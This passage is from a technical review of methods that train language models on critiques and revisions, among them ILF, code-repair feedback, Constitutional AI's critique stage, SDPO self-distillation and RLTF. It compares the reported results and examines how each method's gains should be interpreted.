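$$-\sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

which is ordinary fine-tuning on answers drawn from $p^*$. The trouble is that nobody can draw from $p^*$, because that would require scoring every possible answer.

Importance sampling gets round this by drawing answers from a distribution we do have, called the proposal, and correcting for the difference with weights. ILF uses revisions as the proposal. If $y_0$ is a draft, $f$ a critique and $\rho$ the reviser, then a revision has probability

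$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\, f} \pi(y_0 \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y_0)\; \rho(y \mid x, y_0, f),$$

and each sampled revision should get the weight $p^*(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$. The critique's job is to make good answers turn up often enough in a handful of samples.

These weights can't be computed either, since $q$ sums over every draft and every critique someone might have written. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that $q$ is the same for all the sampled revisions, arguing that good human feedback makes them all equally good. This reason is doubtful because $q$ is the probability of writing a revision, and two equally good summaries can have very different probabilities.

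The assumption hardly matters, because they next let $\beta$ go to infinity, which puts all the weight on the revision with the highest reward. For example, two revisions with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 get 55 and 45 per cent of the weight at $\beta = 1$, and a difference in $q$ could easily reverse the order. At $\beta = 50$ the first outweighs the second by about 22,000 to 1, and for large enough $\beta$ no fixed difference in $q$ can make up for the lower reward. The method then reduces to the last step of the list above, which is to fine-tune on the best of the five.

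The derivation gives a reason to copy good revisions, but it uses five samples to stand in for all possible answers, which only works if the reviser can write something close to the best one. The derivation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that ILF, unlike reinforcement learning, teaches a diverse set of good answers, since with an infinite $\beta$ the target keeps only the top-scoring answer to each prompt.

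The argument also doesn't depend on who the reviser is. If a professional editor replaced FeedME, the same steps would justify training on the editor's text. The derivation therefore can't help determine whether the tuned model could write the better answer before training.

### Following a critique that gives away the fix

ILF works only if the model can revise text according to feedback, so Scheurer and colleagues tested that ability separately. They used a program to generate sentences containing up to ten insults, and asked a model to remove up to three specified words without changing the rest. For example, the model had to delete "jerk" from a sentence calling someone a jerk, a nice person and an idiot. The output counted as correct only if it matched the expected sentence exactly.

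The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time, and the two smaller ones less than 2 per cent. FeedME's results were similar at every size, with 35.8 per cent for the largest model.

This feedback names both the fault and the repair, so the test isolates the ability to carry out an instruction. The smaller models' failures show that a revision can go wrong even when the critique states exactly what to change, although much more capable models, like those in *RefineBench*, now follow far harder feedback most of the time.

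GPT-3 did at least as well as FeedME here, so it could probably revise too, at least for an edit this simple.

### What improved the summaries

Before any fine-tuning, human judges compared several kinds of revision with FeedME's first summaries. A tie counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. Other annotators checked whether each revision had fixed the main problem raised in the critique, including revisions written without access to the critique.

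| Summary | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revised with a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revised with a critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The first row shows the combined effect of a second attempt and an instruction to do better. The gap between the first and second rows is due to the critique's content, and the gap between the second and third is due to selection. Measured by the judges' preferences, the second attempt added 9.4 points, the critique 4.5 and selection 5.2.

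The 4.5-point gain from the critique is the least certain of these, because each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The critique had a much clearer effect on how often revisions fixed the stated problem, raising the rate by nearly 19 points. Fixing that problem affected the judges' preferences less than one might expect, partly because FeedME fixed it almost a third of the time without being told about it.

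The critique accounted for more of the improvement in the 2022 study. Revisions made without a critique beat the originals only 50.3 per cent of the time, so a second attempt alone made almost no difference, while revisions made with one won 60.5 per cent of the time. The researchers wrote the critiques themselves and were supposed to say how to improve the summary, whereas the hired annotators in the other study had more freedom. A critique that says what to fix and how should help more, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also differed in their prompts, judges and number of posts.

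FeedME's choice among its five revisions beat a random choice 56 per cent of the time in a separate test, but picking the longest revision did so 65 per cent of the time. Longer revisions would tend to win if most summaries were too thin, and FeedME's first summaries averaged 29 tokens against 41 for the annotators'. Some of the apparent improvement in judging content may therefore just reflect a preference for longer summaries, which a model can satisfy without learning anything about the post.

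Summaries written by people fixed the critique's main point most often, and Scheurer and colleagues remark that the writers had not received the feedback. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the same annotator wrote both the critique and the ideal summary for each post and was unlikely to repeat a fault they had just pointed out.

### What the tuned model learned

After the fine-tuning, judges compared each model's summaries with the annotators' own. The columns below come from two separate evaluations with different sets of competing summaries, so they are not directly comparable. Each fine-tuned model had 5,000 training examples.

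| System | Preferred to human summaries, first evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 tuned on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 tuned to write a critique, then a revision | – | 26.1% |
| FeedME, best of 64 summaries | – | 45.1% |
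| GPT-3 tuned on revisions, best of 64 | – | 50.8% |

The most informative control is GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's first, unrevised summaries of the same posts. It shows how much of the gain comes from learning to summarise as FeedME does. In the first evaluation, this model beat FeedME by nearly 5 points, and training on the revised summaries added another 4.

Only the smaller study reported how GPT-3 did before training. GPT-3 won 19 per cent of comparisons with summaries by Reddit users before training, 44 per cent after training on 100 of FeedME's first summaries, and 51 per cent after training on 100 revisions. The standard errors are 4 to 5 points, but on these figures about three quarters of the total improvement required no critique. The study described the 51 per cent result as roughly human-level, but the Reddit users' summaries were a weak standard. When the later annotators wrote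 summaries of such posts, judges preferred them to the Reddit users' own 72 per cent of the time.

The comparison with human summaries tests whether better texts make better training data. Judges much preferred the human summaries to the revisions, yet surprisingly, a model trained on the human summaries did no better than one trained on the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues say that ILF outperforms training on human summaries, but it would be safer to say that it is about as good. Its lead was 2.4 points in the first evaluation, where each figure has a standard error of 1.7, and only 0.6 in the second.

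The experiment lacks an important control, which is to fine-tune GPT-3 on revisions that FeedME wrote without a critique, or on the best of five first summaries. Neither set of texts would have required human feedback, and the revisions without a critique were better than the originals. So we know that training on revisions helped a little more than training on drafts, but not that the critiques were responsible.

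The last three rows of the table concern other ways to use the same data. A model that learned to read a first summary, critique it and then revise it did much worse than one that learned to write the revision directly. The researchers attribute this to the added difficulty of writing feedback, or perhaps to their settings. This is only one attempt, but in it, putting the critique into the training text did not teach the model to make good use of a critique.

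The researchers also trained a separate model on the annotators' preferences between pairs of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from FeedME. This beat ILF by 9 points without changing FeedME's weights. FeedME could evidently already write good summaries, but finding them took many samples and the preference model.

Further rounds of critique gave mixed results. The researchers collected new critiques of a tuned model's summaries, had FeedME revise the summaries, and trained again. With 200 examples, two rounds narrowly beat continued training on first-round revisions, by 53.2 to 46.8 per cent. Neither two nor three rounds gave a clear advantage over a GPT-3 trained from scratch on the same number of first-round revisions.

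### FeedME revised and GPT-3 learned

Both summarisation studies used FeedME to revise the summaries but fine-tuned GPT-3, because the researchers could not fine-tune FeedME. The tuned GPT-3 was not a suitable reviser for later rounds because it had never been trained to follow instructions.

This limits what the results show about a model improving on its own answers. FeedME wrote the first summaries, so the critiques described FeedME's mistakes, and GPT-3 learned from corrections to errors it had not made. The derivation, however, assumes that the drafts come from the model being trained. FeedME had also received training that GPT-3 lacked, so GPT-3 could gain from imitating it even if the critiques had improved nothing. The large effect of training on first summaries suggests that most of GPT-3's gain came from this imitation.

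### The same method on code

The obvious fix is to use copies of one model throughout. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. They used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on problems from MBPP, a collection of 974 beginner-level Python problems. They sampled 30 programs for each problem and kept the 321 problems on which every program failed its tests.

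Annotators then picked a failed program that looked easy to fix, explained in words what was wrong and how to repair it, and repaired it with as few changes as possible. In one example, a function had to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The program sorted the list and added the first three numbers, and the annotator wrote that it should ignore negative numbers and zero.

CodeGen-Mono revised programs poorly. Given a human critique and one worked example, it produced a correct program on 2.0 per cent of attempts. With critiques written for other problems, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the model did make some use of the feedback.

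The researchers therefore trained a copy of the model to revise, using 44 repairs written by people. On 128 other problems, 19 per cent of this copy's revisions were correct, and it solved 78 of the problems (61 per cent) at least once in 30 attempts. The researchers took one correct revision for each solved problem and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on these to write programs from the problem descriptions alone.

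Chen, Scheurer and colleagues later tried other revisers in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a peer-reviewed paper that combines the code and summary studies. The table shows the percentage of 100 test problems solved on one attempt and in at least one of ten attempts.

| Programs used for training | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22 | 63 |
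| Annotators' repairs | 33 | 68 |
| Revisions by the trained copy, human critiques | 36 | 68 |
| Revisions by GPT-3.5, human critiques | 34 | 68 |
| Revisions by GPT-4, human critiques | 32 | 65 |
| Revisions by InstructGPT, its own critiques | 19 to 25 | 55 to 59 |

Training on 78 examples raised the model's score from 26 to 36 per cent, which is impressive. (The 2024 abstract gives the gain as 22 to 36, but 22 is the score of a model that had become slightly worse after training on MBPP's solutions.) It is much less clear that the model was learning from itself. People diagnosed each fault and described how to fix it, and the reviser had to be trained on 44 more human repairs before it could follow those descriptions. Unit tests then removed every revision that didn't work. Even with the descriptions, the original model could almost never have written these revisions.

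Replacing the trained copy with GPT-4 brought no improvement. With only 100 test problems, the differences between the three revisers are too small to rank them. The results do suggest that the choice of reviser mattered little once people had supplied the critiques and tests had removed the failures.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret because InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, served as both critic and reviser, and its poor result could come from either role. Its critiques were worse. Of the 50 that the researchers examined, 14 per cent identified no errors in programs that had failed their tests, with comments such as "Great job!", and another 8 per cent were irrelevant. Yet InstructGPT's revisions were often correct even when its critiques were not. A correct revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique was good, because a capable reviser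 may solve the problem without using it.

The gain on ten attempts, from 59 to 68 per cent, doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, because a model often fails all ten attempts at a problem it solves only occasionally.

### Why revisions may be easier to learn from

In both studies, a model learned at least as much from revisions as from texts people wrote from scratch. The researchers attribute this to revisions being closer to what the model would write anyway, which lets it learn the improvement without also learning an unfamiliar style.

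For the summaries, they measured this with the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token of a text. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3's loss was 1.19 on FeedME's first summaries, 1.37 on the revisions and 1.61 on the human summaries, which correspond to typical token probabilities of roughly 30, 25 and 20 per cent. After fine-tuning, a model trained on revisions still predicted new revisions better than a model trained on human summaries predicted new human summaries.

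Familiarity can't be all that matters, since the first summaries were the most familiar texts and gave the worst results of the three. Texts seem to help when they are better than the model's usual output but not too far from it. The loss on human summaries is also higher partly because more than 30 annotators wrote them, each with their own habits, and no amount of training would let a model predict which annotator wrote the next one, whereas a single model, FeedME, wrote all the revisions.

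Code provides a cleaner comparison, because people wrote both the annotators' repairs and MBPP's solutions, and both were correct. The annotators changed as little as possible in the model's own programs. Training on their repairs raised the score from 26 to 33 per cent, while training on MBPP's solutions to the same problems lowered it to 22, so human authorship does not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues found that MBPP's solutions included more programs with a very high perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. They add that repairs target mistakes the model makes, which an independently written solution may not address.

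If revisions are closer to the model's own writing, training on them should change the model less. Scheurer and colleagues expected this and found the opposite. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned and untuned models, which here is the average amount by which the tuned model's log-probability for its own text exceeds the untuned model's. It was 1.10 after training on revisions, 0.83 after training on first summaries and 0.55 after training on human summaries. Measured in the other direction, on text from the untuned model, the order was the same. (Their discussion puts human summaries second, but these are the values they report.)

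They suggest that the larger change may partly explain the larger gain. Another possibility is that training on consistent texts changes a model in one direction, while training on texts by many different people changes it in several directions that partly cancel out. Both sets of texts that changed GPT-3 most came from FeedME, which is consistent with GPT-3 adopting FeedME's general writing style. The measurement may also be misleading, because the researchers sampled text without giving the models any post to summarise. It shows how much the models had changed in general, but is weak evidence of how much their summaries had changed.

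### Constitutional AI

Critiques by people are expensive, so the next step was to have a model write them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this in the first stage of Constitutional AI, their method for training a harmless assistant. Scheurer and colleagues describe that stage as an application of ILF with model-written feedback.

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. In one, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A fixed instruction then asks the model to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. The model writes that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new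 reply advises against breaking in. The process can repeat several times, each time with an instruction drawn at random from a short list of written principles, the "constitution". The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the original prompts and the last revisions.

Here the critic and the reviser are the same model, but the tuned model is probably a different one. Although the paper's abstract says that the researchers tune "the original model", the description of the method says that they tune a pretrained language model, which would not yet have had the training in helpfulness.

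People did not label which replies were harmful, but they supplied the principles and a few worked examples. Kamoi and colleagues objected that, because the critic is told what kind of fault to look for, the revision benefits from a preference that the first prompt left out.

The model could probably already write the better reply. On 221 earlier test conversations, Bai and colleagues' models picked the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies well over 90 per cent of the time. The first reply was harmful because the model had learned to help with whatever a user asked. The researchers said this stage was meant to shift the model's typical replies, so that the reinforcement learning in the second stage would need less exploration to find good ones. Of the experiments here, this is the clearest case of training on revisions to change which of its available answers a model gives.

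Bai and colleagues also tested whether the written critique is necessary by having the model revise its reply directly. They report that critiques made the revisions more harmless. The comparison is fairly strict because the instruction to revise names the same faults as the instruction to criticise, so the critique adds only extra computation and what the model works out about the particular reply. A more capable model might not need to write out this analysis before revising, so the advantage of critiques could well shrink with scale.

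### When a stronger model does the revising

In Self-Refinement Tuning, a method from 2024, GPT-4 does the revising at first. The smaller model being tuned learns from its own revisions only later. The table lists the roles in each study.

| Study | Critic | Reviser | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Scheurer and colleagues) | People | FeedME | GPT-3 |
| Code (Chen and colleagues) | People | A copy of CodeGen-Mono trained on human repairs | Another copy of CodeGen-Mono |
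| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | A model trained to be helpful | The same model | Probably its pretrained predecessor |
| Self-Refinement Tuning, first stage | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | A smaller model |

When GPT-4 revises a weaker model's answer, it can add facts, arguments and working that the weaker model could not have produced. Training the weaker model on the revision is then much like distillation, in which a small model imitates a large one, except that the large model starts from the small one's draft. This may still be worthwhile, since the code study suggests that a model learns more readily from a repaired version of its own answer than from an unrelated good one. But an improvement at this stage can't show that the weaker model had an unused ability. The weaker model's own later revisions are also ambiguous evidence of such an ability, because by then it has been learning from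 GPT-4.

A cleaner experiment would use one set of weights for the draft, the revision and the training, and would compare revisions made with and without a critique as training data. Fine-tuning on whole revisions also makes the model copy every token, including the many that the critique gave no reason to change, and the experiment would need to address this weakness. SDPO, which Hübotter and colleagues compared with fine-tuning on revisions, does not require writing a revision.

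## Experiments that train a model to match itself with feedback in view

In 2026 several research groups tried self-distillation from feedback, a more selective method than copying whole revisions. They showed a model feedback on its own answer, computed how the feedback changed its prediction of each token, and trained it to make the changed predictions without the feedback. The model with feedback in view is called the self-teacher. The self-teacher and the model being trained share the same weights or are close copies, so the model can't improve just by picking up another model's style, as GPT-3 may have done from FeedME. The feedback still usually comes from outside the model.

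### How SDPO works

SDPO, the method behind the range example at the start, repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a question $x$ and writes several answers.
2. A program checks each answer and returns feedback $f$, such as an error message or a failed test. If another answer to the same question was right, $f$ can include that answer too.
3. The self-teacher reads the question and the feedback, then rescores the original answer $y$. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, but it writes nothing new.
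4. Training moves the model's predictions without feedback towards the self-teacher's.

The loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, applied here to the predictions for a single token. Each update treats the self-teacher's predictions as fixed. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

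Hübotter and colleagues show that minimising this loss is a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a token's advantage says how strongly to raise or lower its probability. In SDPO, the advantage of a possible token $v$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

which is positive when the feedback makes the token more likely and negative when it makes it less likely.

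Here is the range example with invented probabilities. The model has written `list(range(1, n` and must choose the next token.

| Next token | Without feedback | With "Don't include n" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plus sign that leads to `n + 1` | 0.7 | 0.1 | log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95 |
| The closing bracket | 0.2 | 0.8 | log(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Training makes the plus sign less likely and the bracket more likely. At earlier tokens, such as `list`, the two sets of predictions are nearly the same, so training barely changes them.

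The usual alternative is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, the answer's reward minus the group's average reward. If a quarter of the answers are right, each token of a wrong answer gets −0.25, including tokens that had nothing to do with the mistake. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, while SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

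One limitation of SDPO is that a single update mostly strengthens continuations to which the model already gives a reasonable probability, because the loss weights each advantage by the token's current probability. The bracket in the example has a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of 1.39, so it contributes 0.28. If its probability were 0.0001, its advantage would be about 9, but it would contribute only 0.0009. The experiments mostly used a related, symmetric divergence that has the same property.

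### Results with one model in both roles

The main test used Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems from early 2025. During training, the model got feedback from half of each problem's tests. In the final score, a problem counted as solved only if the model's answer passed all its tests. The last column of the table averages four scores on unrelated tasks, such as following formatting instructions and answering knowledge questions. All figures are percentages.

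| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's correct answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

The method in the second row is close to ILF, but the same model writes the revisions and is trained on them. It raised the score by nearly 15 points, so training on revisions can work without a different model to imitate. SDPO scored even higher and needs only half as many generated answers per step, because the self-teacher writes none. It also matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many generated answers.

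These scores may not carry over to new problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that SDPO was trained and tested on the same 131 problems. The held-back tests catch programs that pass only the visible tests, but they can't show whether the model got better at programming. The comparison between methods is still informative, since each was trained on the same problems.

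Hübotter and colleagues used separate test questions in science and tool use. The only outside information was whether each answer was right, and the self-teacher saw one of the model's own correct answers as feedback on the wrong ones. Across two models, SDPO averaged about 70 per cent and GRPO about 67, though the difference varied a lot by subject. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B rose from 22.8 per cent to 56.7 with GRPO and 80.0 with SDPO, but in biology both models finished higher with GRPO. Since the model supplied the correct answers itself, these gains are consistent with it already having the ability but seldom using it.

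SDPO's lead on the programming problems could come from the content of the feedback, the separate advantage for each token, or both. To separate the two effects, the researchers averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same one, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both features seem to help.

### How the student can pass its teacher

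The self-teacher can also write its own answers, and their accuracy measures how much the feedback helps before any training. The table compares that accuracy with the model's accuracy after 60 training steps, both in percentages.

| Feedback in view | Self-teacher before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| One of the model's own correct answers, if any | 42.4 | 42.6 |
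| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Given test output alone, the self-teacher scored only about 5 points above the untrained model's 27.9 per cent. A correct answer helped much more, as expected, since the self-teacher could copy it. Adding test output to a correct answer made almost no difference to the self-teacher's accuracy but improved the trained model by nearly 6 points. A self-teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its corrections help the trained model. One likely reason is that test output helps on problems the model has not solved yet, where there is no correct answer to show the self-teacher.

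The self-teacher did worse when its prompt included the failed attempt. Its new program produced the same output as the failed one 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the attempt in the prompt.

The trained model also scored higher than the initial self-teacher, 48.3 per cent to 42.5. This is partly because the self-teacher usually improves during training, as its weights slowly follow the model's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best accuracy was still 48.8 per cent when the self-teacher's weights were frozen at the start, compared with 49.3 for a slowly moving average and 50.6 for a blend of the original and current weights. Even a frozen self-teacher gets better feedback over time, since the model solves more problems and so has more correct answers to show it. The self-teacher's corrections to many different attempts may also together contain more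 information than any single revision would.

The unstable version mentioned at the start, in which the self-teacher always used the current weights, reached only 36.1 per cent at best. Its errors went directly into the next training target.

### Small models and very hard problems

The self-teacher has to interpret the feedback, which small models do poorly. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO beat GRPO only slightly with small models, and its lead grew with model size. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also tried combining the two methods' advantages, weighting GRPO's at 90 per cent and SDPO's at 10 per cent. This clearly helped the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

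Another experiment applied SDPO to single problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. On nine of these, pass@64 was below 0.03, meaning fewer than one attempt in about 2,000 succeeded. The model tried a problem, received the error messages, updated its weights, and tried again. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent for independent sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6 per cent for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. One of the problems was solved only by SDPO, for the first time after 321 attempts.

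On 78 per cent of the hard problems in this part of the study, the initial self-teacher never wrote a correct program, so reading the feedback once would not have been enough. Its corrections still helped the model improve, and after many updates the model wrote correct programs that it could not write at any measurable rate at the start, with or without the feedback.

This is the best evidence that SDPO can do more than increase the frequency of good answers that were already fairly common. The evidence is limited because the researchers kept only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved, and plain sampling solved many of them. The error messages also gave the model new information after each attempt, so the solutions did not come from the model alone.

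### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Song and colleagues (in the text-feedback paper, not *Mind the Gap*) also wanted a model to work without critiques after training, but their model writes a full revision. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on puzzles, mathematics and story writing. The far larger Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques.

The obvious approach is to let the model attempt a problem, read a critique and revise, and to reward both answers. Song and colleagues report that this improves the second answer, but that first answers usually improve only about as much as they do under ordinary training without critiques. The table shows the accuracy of first answers as a percentage, except for stories, which a judge marked out of ten.

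| Task | Before training | Reward only, one answer | Reward for both answers | Also learns from revisions | Also predicts critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
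| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

(The mathematics rows are for models trained on DAPO, the problem set from the self-training experiment described earlier.)

The critiques made little difference to the first answer except on Binary Matrix, where rewarding both answers raised first-answer accuracy to 95 per cent. The reward may partly explain the small effect elsewhere, because it didn't favour getting the answer right the first time. An episode ended as soon as an answer was right, so a model earned the same total whether it succeeded at once or after a critique.

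Song and colleagues offer two remedies, each of which adds a term to this training. In RLTF-SD, the model learns to write its revision $y_1$ from the original prompt $x_0$. The update raises $\log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)$ in proportion to

$$A = R(x_0, y_1) - \bar{R}_0,$$

where $R$ is the revision's reward and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts at the same problem. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight are right after the critique. Each revision then gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the model has a strong reason to learn it. GRPO would subtract the average of the revisions instead, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The better the critiques worked, the less the model would learn from them.

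The revisions come from a prompt that contains the critique, so optimising first answers exactly would require weighting each update by $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, where $x_0$ is the original prompt and $x_1$ is the prompt with the critique. ILF had to approximate the same kind of correction. The weight is a product of per-token ratios, so if a typical ratio were 0.95, the weight for a 200-token revision would be about 0.00004. A few revisions with unusually large weights would then dominate training. Dropping the weight worked better in practice, and it also means the model learns revisions it would hardly ever have written without the critique.

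Imitating only the correct revisions, as rejection sampling does, also underperformed RLTF-SD. That method ignores wrong revisions, whereas RLTF-SD makes them less likely.

In the other method, RLTF-FM, the model also learns to predict the critique of its answer. This provides a detailed training signal when every attempt fails and the reward gives none, though it doesn't directly teach the model a better answer. RLTF-FM beat RLTF-SD on all three puzzles and on MATH500. After training, the model could also critique its own answers. When it used these critiques to revise for up to five rounds, it improved more than a model trained only with rewards, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

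The content of the critiques mattered, since RLTF-SD did much worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with only a statement of whether the answer was correct. A model almost thirty times the size of Llama-3.1-8B wrote the critiques, so the larger model's knowledge probably accounts for some of the improvement. In their examples, one critique stopped the smaller model from claiming that every problem was impossible, which needs little new knowledge, but others corrected its arithmetic and reasoning.

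### Wording the feedback for the self-teacher

In the comparison introduced earlier, Kara and Ersoy found that critiques worked better than reference solutions as training context. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 answers to each. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques with access to the reference solution.

| Training | Average accuracy | Majority answer right | At least one of 12 right |
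|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution in view | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Self-distillation, critique in view | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

On the 30 test problems, the critique leads by four in the majority column and by one in the last column. Kara and Ersoy used these same problems to pick the best point in training for each measure, so the exact figures are probably optimistic.

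The critique and the reference solution both reveal the answer, because the critique continues from the corrected step to the end of the solution. They differ mainly in wording. The critic had to copy the model's correct steps, replace the first wrong step with a correct one, and continue in the model's own notation. When the self-teacher was given a reference solution instead, it lowered the probability of almost every token, even in an entirely correct answer.

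Small changes to the critique had large effects on the self-teacher. If the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the self-teacher favoured the wrong step again. If the critic wrote "This step is correct" without repeating the step, the self-teacher lowered the probability of the model's correct wording. Kara and Ersoy suspect a copying mechanism inside language models that continues a familiar passage the way it continued before. That would also explain why showing SDPO's self-teacher the failed attempt led to more repeated failures.

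A context can also reveal the answer without showing the method. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic in base nine without telling it about the change of base. When the self-teacher was given full worked solutions and its weights followed the model's at a moderate rate, the trained model did 89 per cent of its identifiable calculations in base nine. When the self-teacher was given only the final answers, the share never rose above 3 per cent, whatever the update rate. The self-teacher had to produce its own working, and it kept using base ten.

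### Feedback from another model or from itself

Zuin and colleagues also compared feedback from GPT-5 mini with feedback that Qwen2.5-7B wrote about its own answers. Both models received the reference answer and had to write a few short instructions without stating the solution.

On chemistry questions, with the right loss, self-written feedback let the model improve by about 36 points, as much as the best ordinary fine-tuning, and that loss caused no extra forgetting. The same loss reduced the gain when GPT-5 mini wrote the feedback. On base-nine arithmetic, GPT-5 mini had trouble accepting the unusual convention, and its reasoning became so long that the researchers abandoned the full comparison. A more capable critic is therefore not always better for this purpose.

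The test used only one model and two runs per setting, and only one subject included both writers. It also provides little evidence about self-correction, because the model could see the reference answer when it wrote its feedback.

### What the model forgets

Training on a new task often damages a model's other abilities. Zuin and colleagues measured this in 1,200 self-distillation runs with two models and five tasks. For each run, they recorded the gain on the new task and the average change on five general benchmarks. In these runs, the self-teacher saw a full reference answer.

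Two of the tasks contradict what the models already do: the arithmetic in base nine, and a task that rotates the compass by 90 degrees, so that "north" means east. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points, first the gain on the task and then the change on the general benchmarks. The last two columns differ in the source of the answers that the self-teacher scores.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation, self-teacher's answers | Self-distillation, model's own answers |
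|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +25 / −3.4 | +28 / −2.3 | +27 / −1.7 |
| Chemistry | +36 / −5.7 | +33 / −0.8 | +36 / −2.4 |
| Grid directions | +72 / −7.7 | +61 / −1.6 | +54 / −0.6 |
| Grid directions, rotated | +97 / −13.1 | +88 / −1.8 | +26 / −0.8 |
| Arithmetic in base nine | +59 / −7.9 | +51 / −2.8 | +34 / −3.3 |

On most tasks, self-distillation caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, but the model usually learned somewhat less too. The LiveCodeBench results show the same pattern. Training with SDPO lowered scores on unrelated tasks by 1.1 points, while fine-tuning on the self-teacher's answers lowered them by 2.1.

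Correcting a model's own attempts works less well when the task contradicts what the model learned earlier. On the rotated compass, the model gained 88 points from training on the self-teacher's answers and only 26 from training on its own. Its own answers keep following the ordinary compass, so most of the corrections come after it has already gone the wrong way. The weighting in the loss probably makes this worse, since the model gives the right moves very little probability. On tasks that did not contradict earlier learning, it made little difference whether the answers came from the model or the self-teacher.

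Zuin and colleagues also help to explain why earlier results disagree about whether to freeze the self-teacher's weights. Hübotter and colleagues did slightly better when those weights moved towards the model's by 1 per cent per step than when they were frozen. Kim and colleagues did better with frozen weights than with a rate of 5 per cent. In Zuin and colleagues' 1,200 runs, raising the rate from zero usually improved learning up to a point that depended on the task and the model, and then made it worse, which is consistent with both earlier results.

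### How a solution in view can harm reasoning

There is no need for a self-teacher to express doubt when it is given the solution, but the trained model will have to answer without the solution. Kim and colleagues measured how much the solution changes a model's writing. They took 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, got right only some of the time, and counted uses of ten words that usually signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

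| In view | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution's final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The full solution, with its working | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

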